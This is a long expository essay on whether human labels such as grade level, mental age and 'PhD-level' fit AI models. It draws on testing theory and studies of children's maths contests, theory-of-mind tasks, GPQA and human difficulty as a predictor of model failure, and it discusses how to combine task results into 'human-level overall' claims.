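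Sources differ slightly on what the number means. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains a fourth grader's 6.0 as the result expected if a sixth grader took the fourth-grade test. SUNY Cortland describes a sixth grader who gets 50 points on the sixth-grade test and receives a 9.3 because ninth graders in their third month average 50 on the ninth-grade test. The sixth grader and the ninth graders took different tests, and the ninth graders probably know more.

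"At grade level" has two meanings. Teachers tend to mean that a pupil can keep up with the class. In testing, it often means the score of the middle pupil, so half the pupils in any grade are below grade level by definition. The level also depends on the test. Reinking (2026) points out that a child who tests at fourth grade in one state may test at third or fifth grade after moving to another.

### Thurstone on mental age

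Mental age goes back to the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who tested children in the early twentieth century. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone attacked the idea in 1926. Thurstone, in *The Mental Age Concept*, showed that people were using two definitions without noticing that they differ:

- the age at which the average child gets this score
- the average age of the children who get this score

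Suppose the children tested have an average age of 9, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and that scores correlate with age at 0.8. Average scores then rise by 0.4 standard deviations per year of age, so the average child reaches a score one standard deviation above the mean at age 11.5. The children who get this score, however, have an average age of 10.6. Both calculations are correct, so the same performance has two mental ages, 0.9 years apart.

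Thurstone's main objection was that neither definition works well for adults. Average scores on the tests of his day stopped rising at about 16. By the first definition, someone with the average adult score has a mental age of 16, 40 and every age in between. By the second, that person's mental age depends on how many people of each age the tester included. One could fix the first definition by choosing the lowest age that fits, but Thurstone asked why anyone would turn a test score into an age at all.

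He proposed giving the percentage of a stated group that scores lower. An eight-year-old might do better than 70% of eight-year-olds and 50% of ten-year-olds. This gives people the comparison with older children that they want, and it also works for adults and machines. A model has no age or school year, but it can have a rank among the people who took the same test. The child and the model in the example above would still have the same rank, because rank also depends only on the total score.

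### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score whichever group they come from. Without it, equal scores may not mean equal ability. A maths test full of questions about baseball averages would underrate children who are good at maths but have never seen a game.

Testers look for items that show differential item functioning, meaning that they are harder for one group than for another group of the same ability. The usual check compares people with the same total score. Suppose 100 children and 100 models all score 12 out of 20, and 95 of the children but only 60 of the models solve a certain first-grade item. The children's odds of success are 95 to 5, or 19, and the models' are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the odds ratio is about 13. The Educational Testing Service, which produces many American exams, treats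 a ratio above roughly 1.9 as large.

The method assumes that most items behave alike in both groups, because otherwise the total score is a poor way to match test takers. That assumption may be false for most of the test when the groups are children and models. The method can then still show that the groups differ, but not which items behave differently or what a child and a model with the same total have in common. Dropping the items that differ, as test makers do for two groups of people, might leave little of the test.

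### Theory of mind and children's ages

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and want. The standard test uses stories about false beliefs. In one story, a person sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child being tested has to say what the person thinks is inside. Most children can answer such questions by about age five.

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of his false-belief tasks, performing like a seven-year-old, and that a November 2022 version solved 93%, performing like a nine-year-old. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) recounts that these results led to the claim that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously, since nobody had designed or trained the models for these tasks.

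Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks with small changes to the stories. When he made the bag transparent, the model still answered that the person in the story believed the bag held chocolate. A nine-year-old would almost certainly realize that the person could see through the plastic.

Kosinski later made the test stricter. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly about eight stories, including control stories in which the person's belief was true. The November 2022 model, which had matched nine-year-olds on the first version, now passed 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75%, which he compared with six-year-olds. The stricter scoring explains some of this mismatch, but a child's age would not depend so much on how the examiner wrote the control questions.

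Age labels make some sense for children's understanding of other minds, because children acquire these skills in a fairly regular order. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu gave preschoolers five tasks, from understanding that people want different things to understanding that someone can hide a feeling. About four in five children fitted a single order exactly, passing every task up to some point and failing every later one. Later research found that Chinese children learn two of the steps in the opposite order, so the sequence is not universal. In *CogToM*, models did well on many tasks about beliefs and badly on tasks about what a character can see, which suggests that they don't follow the children's sequence closely.

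A fairer comparison gives children and models the same tests. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) did this with 11 models and children aged 7 to 10, using rewritten versions of advanced tests. The GPT models trained to follow instructions often outscored the children, while models without such training mostly failed. Models have since improved, and the survey concludes that strong commercial models now score at or sometimes above the human average on standardized tests, but it leaves open whether they have an ability that generalizes. Ullman's objection applies even when scores are high, and only tests on new variations could answer it.

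### School grades in mathematics

Grade labels are most likely to be accurate for school maths. *CMATH* (2023) tested models on word problems from Chinese elementary schools and counted a score above 60% as a pass. GPT-4 passed all six grades, ChatGPT passed grades 1 to 4, and a much smaller model, ChatGLM2-6B, passed grades 1 and 2. Accuracy fell as the grade rose. Grade-equivalent scores can assign a grade whose material was never tested, but *CMATH* tested each model on every grade, so "fourth-grade level" was a reasonable summary of ChatGPT's performance on this test.

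Several studies using questions with pictures report the opposite trend. In *MathVista* (2023), models did better on high school questions than on elementary or college ones. GPT-4V scored 61.8% on the high school questions, compared with 58.2% for people, and was furthest behind people on the elementary ones. In *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which uses problems from the Kangaroo contest, accuracy rose with the difficulty level.

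*Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (Cherian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed data. It used all 840 problems from the American Kangaroo exams of 2020 to 2024, which roughly 30,000 children sat each year. Children of every grade averaged about 60% to 70% on their own exams. Cherian and colleagues conclude that the models lack the foundations to solve young children's problems but get better at higher grades. Of the three models they studied most closely, Gemini-Pro improved most steeply with grade level.

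| Grades | Problems with a picture | Gemini-Pro, all problems | With a picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 69.2% |
| 3–4 | 85% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 72.2% |
| 5–6 | 83% | 25.3% | 21.8% | 42.3% |
| 7–8 | 65% | 30.7% | 21.7% | 47.2% |
| 9–10 | 52% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 58.3% |
| 11–12 | 49% | 41.3% | 20.6% | 61.0% |

The problems have five options, so Gemini-Pro did no better than guessing on the ones with pictures, whatever the grade. Its overall score rose with grade because exams for older children have fewer pictures. With the same share of pictures as in grades 1 and 2, it would have scored about 25% on grades 11 and 12. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on picture problems fell steadily with grade, from 45.8% to 30.1%, as expected if higher grades are harder. On text-only problems it scored 100% in grades 1 and 2, which had only 13 such problems, and about 60% from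 grade 5 upwards.

So the reversed trend comes largely from pictures, and the data don't show that these models found older children's reasoning easier. Grade level is still a poor scale for the models, because their results depended more on whether a problem had a picture than on its grade, while pictures hardly affected children's results. Within each exam, children's solve rates also correlated only weakly with the models' results, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.27. Some of that weakness is noise, since a model's answer to each problem is scored only as right or wrong.

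The models' percentile ranks among children varied erratically from grade to grade. On the 2024 exams, Claude 3 Sonnet was at the 71st percentile of first graders, the 8th of sixth graders and the 73rd of ninth graders. *M3Kang* found a similar pattern in Catalonia with a newer model, Kimi-Thinking-2506, which was at the 47th percentile on the lowest level, above the 94th on levels 3 to 6, and at the 78th on the highest. On problems in languages that are rare on the internet, it fell to the 42nd percentile or lower on every level.

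*MathSight* (2025) found a similar pattern in university maths, where models did better on graduate problems than on undergraduate ones. The paper suggests that there may have been too few undergraduate problems, and that a larger share of them needed long calculations in which errors accumulate.

One could object that these models learned from the whole internet at once, so they shouldn't be expected to follow the school curriculum. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) built a model that comes closer to a schoolchild. They filtered educational web text to remove anything taught after fifth grade, then trained a 5-billion-parameter model on the remaining 88 billion tokens. They also trained an identical model on unfiltered text.

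In one respect the model has a grade level. It answered science questions from the elementary curriculum about as well as its training would suggest and did much worse on topics taught later. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, it described a cat with two faces. In maths it roughly matched the unfiltered model up to fifth grade and then fell further behind with each grade. On eighth-grade problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each, it solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered model.

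The model was trained on a schoolchild's reading, which set a rough upper limit on its ability. A grade label describes that limit quite well. Within the grades it covered, though, the model didn't learn skills in the order children do. It was better at dividing by numbers with several digits than by single-digit numbers, which children learn first. One possible reason is that a larger divisor leaves a shorter answer (8,432 ÷ 4 is 2,108, while 8,432 ÷ 34 is 248).

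### PhD-level

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", as Futurism reported. Such claims are usually based on scores on GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject scored 65% on GPQA, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the subject scored 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web. GPT-4 scored 39%. Most current scores are for the 198 hardest questions, called GPQA Diamond. The highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*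 is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%.

The models' scores look sound. Epoch AI compared companies' GPQA figures with its independent runs and found no significant differences for the top models, although its margin of error was too wide to rule out a gap of a few points. The human baseline is less certain. Artificial Analysis lists a baseline of 65% beside the Diamond scores, but that figure seems to be for the full set. Specialists should do better on the Diamond questions than on the rest, because Diamond includes only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* gives an expert baseline of around 70%. GPT-6 Astra scores far above both baselines.

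On this test, "PhD-level" understates the breadth of a model that scores 96% across all three subjects. The outsiders were largely people with doctoral training in other sciences, so someone with a PhD would typically score 65% in their own subject and about 34% in the other two. That averages to about 44% on a test split evenly between the three.

The term "PhD level" can mislead because people expect someone with a PhD to have easier skills too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, called talk of PhD intelligence nonsense at the All-In Summit in September 2025, according to Windows Central. He said that chatbots can make mistakes in high school maths and simple counting if the question is phrased in a certain way. Analytics India Magazine quotes his explanation: "We are lacking consistency."

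His objection targets the second premise. He accepts that models can answer the hard questions but denies that they can therefore answer the easy ones. A defender could correctly reply that people with PhDs also fall for trick questions, and that newer models count short words correctly if they reason first. But models have also failed easy tasks without trick wording, such as reading clocks and counting long rows of identical symbols. The third premise is also in doubt, because a doctorate mostly certifies several years of research that produced something new, which a four-option question can't test.

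"PhD level" is also a loose label for questions. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam as a PhD-level benchmark and cites a sample question that asks for the name of Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. Most people with PhDs would not know the answer, but a teenager who loves myths might. The exam's questions have in common that specialists proposed them and models failed them. The experts score around 90% in their own fields but would presumably do badly in one another's.

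### The case for the labels

Labels like these survive partly because they are quick to understand. A parent learns more from hearing that a tutoring program handles fifth-grade maths than from a table of solve rates. The labels can also be accurate within a narrow subject, where questions that are harder for people tend to be harder for machines too. ChatGPT's results on the Chinese word problems fitted a grade label, and in Li and colleagues' exam study, SAT maths showed the closest match with students. Someone with a factual question about organic chemistry can reasonably take "PhD-level" to mean that a current model will probably get it right.

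A label also predicts the total score on another test with the same mix of items, as the 20-item example showed, and sometimes that is all a buyer needs. It misleads when people use it to predict how the machine will do on easier items, other subjects or other formats, though such predictions would be sensible for a person.

### What a better label would report

Under the American testing profession's standards, as the National Academies summarise them, test makers should state what a test is meant to measure, which population it is for and how people should interpret the scores. A label for a machine could meet the same requirements in a few lines by naming the test, the date and the tools allowed, and giving the solve rate at each level alongside the total. It would also compare the machine with a stated group of people who took the same items, by percentile as Thurstone suggested. Kevin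 Weil of OpenAI partly does this when he says that models are better than 90% of graduate students, but he would need to add which students and at what.

The most useful addition to a grade-level label is the failure rate on items at or below that level. In the 20-item example, the child failed none of the 12 items at or below third grade, and the model failed five. Adding these counts to the label, as in "third-grade level, failed 5 of 12 items at or below it," takes only a few more words and shows a teacher how the two differ.

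For GPT-6 Astra, such a label might be "GPT-6 Astra correctly answers 96% of 198 hard four-option science questions. People with PhDs in the subject score roughly 70% on them. The test does not cover laboratory work, original research or everyday tasks."

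## Predicting where a model will fail

A label such as "PhD-level" is useful mainly for predicting whether a model will get the next question right. The simplest prediction is that models fail where people would. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve models from BLOOM, an open research project. Some were trained only to predict text, and others were also trained to follow instructions.

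| Task | Items | Feature used to rank difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | how often a digit has to be carried |
| Unscrambling words of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | how little known the city is |
| Science questions, from basic to graduate level | about 1,500 | people's ratings |
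| Rearranging information, such as dates, schedules and lists | 730 | length of the text and how much of it must change |

The researchers gave every model each item in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. To place the five tasks on one scale, they asked people, mostly non-experts, how likely someone would be to fail. They then fitted curves that turn each feature into an expected failure rate. The rate was 35% for adding 24,427 and 7,120, and 50% for unscrambling "ngiotuq" (quoting). The scale is only a proxy for difficulty because it is based on people's expectations rather than how often they fail.

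Every model's accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, and the correlations were high on all five tasks except for the BLOOM models on addition. But the models also failed on very easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on science items up to medium difficulty. On the other tasks, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on medium and hard items.

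Early models often gave no usable answer, which warned the user. Later models nearly always gave a plausible answer, right or wrong, and were rarely more likely to avoid answering harder items. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused this by penalising answers that hedge, and that training on more difficult text may explain why the models' improvements came on harder items.

People checking the answers didn't make up for this. In a second study, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or evasive. They often accepted wrong answers, even on items they could recognise as hard. Models made few errors and people checked reliably only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. An anagram is easy to check because one only has to compare the letters.

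### How a strong correlation can leave no safe zone

Human difficulty can predict a model's errors well without identifying any range of items where the model is safe to use. Suppose two models attempt items sorted by human difficulty into five equal bands, with these invented solve rates.

| Band | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 85% | 100% |
| Second | 75% | 100% |
| Third | 60% | 100% |
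| Fourth | 45% | 0% |
| Hardest | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

Model A's solve rate falls at every step, so its Spearman correlation with difficulty is −1. Model B's is −0.87, because its solve rate is the same in several bands. Yet a user who can judge difficulty would never get a wrong answer from B, and would get one from A on 15% of the easiest items. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a separate measure, difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. Models trained to follow instructions solved more items than the raw models but scored lower on this measure.

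The correlations also describe groups of items. Zhou and colleagues sorted each task's items into 30 bands and averaged over the 15 wordings, which removes most of the noise. If a model's success falls steadily from 80% on the easiest items to 20% on the hardest, the correlation over bands is −1, but the correlation between an item's difficulty and the result of a single attempt is only about −0.35. Human difficulty can therefore give a good estimate of how many errors a model will make on 1,000 questions and a poor one of whether it will get the next question right. (The wide range of difficulty, from one-digit to 100-digit sums, also raises the correlation.)

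### Newer models

In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed similar lapses in four later models: OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of the correct answer, "yummy". The researchers picked these examples to make the point, so they don't show how common such lapses are.

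GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, showed the same pattern on the Dutch word puzzles. It failed far more often on puzzles that people missed, but it also missed some that all three people solved. The pattern was less regular for small models. Van Noord and Voors report that Mistral 7B solved 8.2% of the puzzles that all three people solved, 1.9% of those that two solved and 6.4% of those that one solved.

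Other recent studies disagree about how well human difficulty predicts model failure, possibly because they use different kinds of task. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, people and models answered 160 questions about the best explanation for something. People averaged 82.5% on the questions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. The share of models that solved a question had a correlation of 0.67 with people's accuracy, after adjusting for the question's length. That is strong agreement, but people's overall average of 78.8% implies that R1 missed only about 17 questions. People did worse than guessing on those 17, so some of them may have been misleading or had a wrong answer key.

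*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) found weaker agreement on videos that test physical reasoning. The correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.38, so human difficulty accounted for about 14% of the variation in model difficulty. On the videos that fewer than half the people judged correctly, people scored 30.7% and the video model V-JEPA2 scored 50.4%. The human score was low because the researchers had selected videos that people got wrong, and V-JEPA2's score was close to chance, so the gap doesn't show that V-JEPA2 understands physics better.

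Longer reasoning may further weaken the link between human difficulty and model failure. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) pairs ten years of maths questions from South Korea's university entrance exam with the national error rate on each. It reports that more reasoning changed both how many questions models solved and which ones, and that models gained on the hardest questions but sometimes did worse by overthinking. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as models reason more, they solve many of the competition problems that people find difficult, and human difficulty stops predicting which ones they fail. None of these studies repeats the 2024 design across several tasks, so they can't show whether any current model has a range of easy items on which it makes no errors.

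### What people expect of a model

People use human difficulty to predict a model's results even when it has no predictive value. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) took 414 multiple-choice maths questions from TIMSS, an international test for schools, and measured their difficulty by giving them to adults online, with about 41 answers per question. In August 2023 ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the questions, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about a fifth of them at every level of human difficulty, and the slope of its results against human difficulty was −0.001, with a standard error of 0.001.

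Dreyfuss and Raux paid participants to forecast the chance that ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person had answered each question correctly. For every 10-point increase in a question's difficulty for people, forecasts fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. An accurate forecast would have been about 80% for both.

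The slope for ChatGPT (−0.32) may be smaller than the slope for other people (−0.65) only because participants had a higher opinion of ChatGPT's maths, rather than because they relied less on human difficulty when judging a machine. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for other people was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

Participants also saw the result of one more question and could revise a forecast. A failure lowered their forecasts more if the question was easy for people, and a success raised them more if the question was hard. This is a sensible way to judge anyone who fits the Rasch model, since failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability. It was a mistake when judging ChatGPT, because its failures on easy questions were no more informative about its ability than its failures on hard ones.

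Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference across 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and then asked about the first question again. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their forecast, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change it. They collected 18,972 forecasts in all. People were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one.

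Some of these inferences were reasonable but wrong. Llama 2 70B kept track of the players' positions in a puzzle about a soccer team but failed a nearly identical one. A person who saw the first answer would have expected the second to be right.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a better model can be less useful when people infer what it can do from its answers to other questions. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user has 100 questions of each type. She sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so she asks it only those questions and gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones. She decides that the second can do all maths, so she asks it everything and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. She is worse off with the second model only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right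 one helps her.

To see whether this happens, the study estimated what people would expect of eight real models and scored how well those expectations matched the results. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best, at 0.569. When each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca came first, at 0.392. With that weighting, the score is almost the same as the average chance of failure people would have assigned to the questions a model got wrong. People would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. The reversal fits the argument, but a one-point difference from 500 sampled pairs per model is weak evidence.

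*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used item response models, which include Rasch's, to describe how able people think an AI system is and how hard they think it finds each topic. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Without feedback, they rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves and other people 0.8 points above. They also expected the AI's results to vary less from topic to topic than a person's.

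Feedback on actual scores corrected most of this within four to six sets. Still, after 16 sets, participants rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. Participants quickly learned a model's average score, but the study doesn't show that they learned which questions the model would miss.

### Delegating work to a model

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether repeated feedback would teach people where to use an AI. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths question to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. Half of the questions had a blue label and half had a green one.

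| Questions | Person solves | AI solves |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Green, hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to send blue questions to the person and green ones to the AI, which gives 72% correct overall, compared with 66% for sending everything to the AI. When the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described in the instructions as something that acts, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% did, and the share that chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

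Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the over-use to the belief that ability falls on a single scale. Someone who sees the AI beat people on the hard questions concludes that it must also be better on the easy ones.

People can also trust a good system too little. The researchers worked with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. They collected pairs of real conversations in which Dewey gave equally useless answers to the same question, but one answer was more understandable than the other. For instance, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, less understandably, advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Afterwards, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the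 chatbot, or roughly 15 people and 6 people.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction misguided, because users rated most of Dewey's answers highly useful and a strange error is weak evidence about the rest. Strange errors may even be safer, since a parent who asked about car seats would notice that advice on baby food was wrong, but might follow a wrong answer that looked right.

Professionals also misjudge which tasks suit a model. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On a set of realistic tasks that suited the model, consultants using it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely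 to reach the correct solution than those without. This shows that experts can accept a model's mistakes, but a single task picked for the purpose doesn't show how often that happens in consulting.

### Why a higher average may not help

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats uneven ability as a problem of missing information and compares an AI model to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can do, and the spans between them are tasks on which it has to guess from its nearest knowledge, so longer spans are riskier.

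Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of 6 metres, the bridge is safe for them by the engineer's average but not by the average they experience. Similarly, if users spend more time in the regions a model covers badly, a benchmark that samples well-covered and badly covered regions equally will understate how often they meet its weak spots.

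Splitting every span in half doubles the number of pylons and gives spans of 1 and 4 metres. The average span the walker experiences halves to 3.4 metres, but 80% of the distance is still on the longer spans. Spacing the same number of pylons evenly would give an average of 2.5 metres. Gans concludes that making models larger lowers the error rate without making it less uneven. This conclusion depends on his assumption that new knowledge lands at random. Developers who looked for the widest gaps and trained on them first would also reduce the unevenness.

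He also compares a user who can't see the spans with one who can and avoids the long ones. By his formulas, at the reliability where the first user would gain nothing from the model, the second would gain about a third of the value of an error-free model.

A model with higher average accuracy can leave a user worse off. Suppose a user has 100 questions, gains 1 from each right answer and loses 20 from each wrong one. She can tell routine questions from specialist ones but can't spot errors in the answers.

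| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions right | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Specialist questions right | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| All questions right | 60% | 90% |
| Gain from using it only where that pays | 50 | 0 |

With the older model she asks only routine questions and gains 50. The newer model would lose her 45 − 5 × 20 = −55 on either kind of question, so she can't use it at all. If something marked its ten errors, she would gain 90. Even without such marks, the newer model is better for her whenever a wrong answer loses her less than four times what a right one gains.

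### Other ways to predict failure

The most direct alternative to predicting a model's failures from human difficulty is to test the model on similar items. This can work well when the items are grouped in a meaningful way. In OpenAI's figures for its own research work, for example, the kind of task mattered much more than its length.

However, it takes many tests to establish that a model is safe to use. A model that solves 30 similar items in a row could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row. The next item also has to resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the model's performance, which people can't always judge, as the two soccer puzzles show. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks built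 from the same dataset, so a good record in a subject wasn't enough to predict success on a new task in it.

Other models' failures are a fairly good guide to where a model will fail. On METR's tasks, models tended to succeed on the same ones even after the researchers controlled for human working time, so other models' results add information that this human measure lacks. In the video study, two models both failed an average of 41% of the items that at least one of them got wrong, compared with 26% for a model and a person. If two models fail equally often, a 41% overlap means that when one fails, the other also fails 58% of the time.

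Other models' failures can predict where a model will fail only after someone has marked their answers. On a new question, a user can see only whether several models agree. Disagreement means at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because models share many errors.

Asking a model how confident it is predicts its failures poorly, though it would be the most convenient method because it needs no other test. In Li and colleagues' exam study, models' forecasts of difficulty were on average little better than guessing at identifying the questions they themselves would get wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. They recognised the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a misleading detail reduced their accuracy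 most on the problems they had rated easy.

*SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models were less accurate on questions that experts rated as harder, but their accuracy had no such relation to the confidence or difficulty they reported themselves. On that task, expert ratings were the better guide to where a model would fail.

Signals that don't rely on asking may be more useful. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared several. Three tracked how hard a problem is across a population of solvers better than the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens:

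- how often its answer changes when the problem is reworded
- how much the meaning of its answers varies over repeated attempts
- how long its solutions are

The link held even among problems the model had solved, so these signals partly measure a problem's general difficulty and are an imperfect warning that a given answer is wrong. Repeated attempts also can't expose an error the model makes every time. GPT-5 never solved some of METR's tasks, and a user who ran it ten times on one of them might see ten similar failures.

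Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can train a simple formula on them to predict, before the model answers, whether it will succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used such predictions to choose a model for each question, sending school word problems that nearly all models solve to cheaper models and competition maths to stronger ones. But the predictions got worse as the models' reasoning became more effective, so they were least reliable for the models that made the fewest mistakes.

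## What "human-level overall" can mean

Someone who calls a model "human-level overall" has to combine its results on many tasks into one verdict. There are at least four ways to do so:

- The average claim: the model's score, averaged over a stated set of tasks, is at least as high as the average person's.
- The most-tasks claim: the model does at least as well as the median person on more than half of the tasks in a stated set.
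- The every-task claim: the model does at least as well as the median person on every task.
- The best-person claim: on every task, the model outdoes whoever is best at it.

The table below applies them to two models and five tasks. The scores are invented, and for simplicity the average and the median person score the same.

| Task | Median person | Best person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
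| Science questions | 30% | 90% | 95% | 40% |
| Translation in five languages | 10% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Summarising a report | 70% | 95% | 65% | 75% |
| Reading clocks | 90% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| Learning a new game | 80% | 100% | 55% | 35% |
| Average | 56% | | 73% | 40% |

| Claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | true | false |
| Most tasks | false (2 of 5) | true (3 of 5) |
| Every task | false | false |
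| Best person | false (2 of 5) | false (0 of 5) |

Model A passes on average because its large lead in translation outweighs its shortfalls on three other tasks. Model B is slightly ahead on three tasks and far behind on the other two, but either model could be reported as human-level overall.

These disagreements arise because the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. If people and machines fitted a single Rasch model, a machine with the median person's ability would match that person's solve rate on every task. The claims that a machine is human-level on average, on most tasks and on every task would then become true at the same time, so there would be no need to specify which one was meant.

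### Choosing and weighting the tasks

Whether a model matches people on average depends on how much each task counts. In the table, science and translation make up 40% of the total. If they made up less than about 22%, with the rest shared equally among the other three tasks, model A would fall below the human average. Any model that is ahead on some tasks and behind on others can be ahead or behind overall, depending on the weights.

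Counting tasks instead of averaging scores doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the tester lists each of the five languages as a separate task and model A beats the median person in all of them. Model A is then ahead on six tasks out of nine, so the claim that it is ahead on most tasks becomes true, although the model hasn't changed. The claim that a model is ahead on every task doesn't depend on weights, but a critic can always make it false by adding a task that the model does badly.

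The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, conclude that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. They write that one formula might put a system at 3.56, and an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. Their argument is convincing for a score with no particular purpose. But an employer who weights tasks by the hours that staff spend on them has a good reason for those weights, and she can learn something useful about her own firm from the result.

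*SuperGLUE* (2019) is a set of language-understanding tests on which the first models scored nearly 20 points below people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists the later scores of the five best systems on SuperGLUE's eight main tasks and two extra diagnostic ones. Averaged over the eight main tasks, all five systems score higher than people, with 92.0 to 92.9 against 91.5. Averaged over all ten, only one does, by 0.2 points. VEGA v2 has the highest average of the five on the eight tasks but the lowest on all ten, because its score on one diagnostic test was no better than guessing.

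### Different dates for different tasks

A model that trails people by different amounts on different tasks will pass them at different times. Suppose it trails by the amounts below, in Rasch-scale units, and gains two units a year on every task.

| Task | Gap today | Passes the median person | Lead when the last task is passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | now | 6 |
| W | 1 | in 6 months | 5 |
| X | 2 | in 1 year | 4 |
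| Y | 4 | in 2 years | 2 |
| Z | 6 | in 3 years | 0 |

The model reaches human level on most tasks after one year. The average gap is 2.6 units, so the model matches people on average after about 16 months. It reaches human level on every task after three years. By then it leads by six units on task V, so it succeeds 99.8% of the time on items that the median person solves half the time.

Faster progress would bring the dates closer together but wouldn't reduce these leads, because each lead equals the difference between two starting gaps. If the rate of progress doubled, all five tasks would be done in 18 months, and the model would still be six units ahead on V. The leads would shrink only if developers improved the model faster on its weak tasks than on its strong ones, which they have good reason to do.

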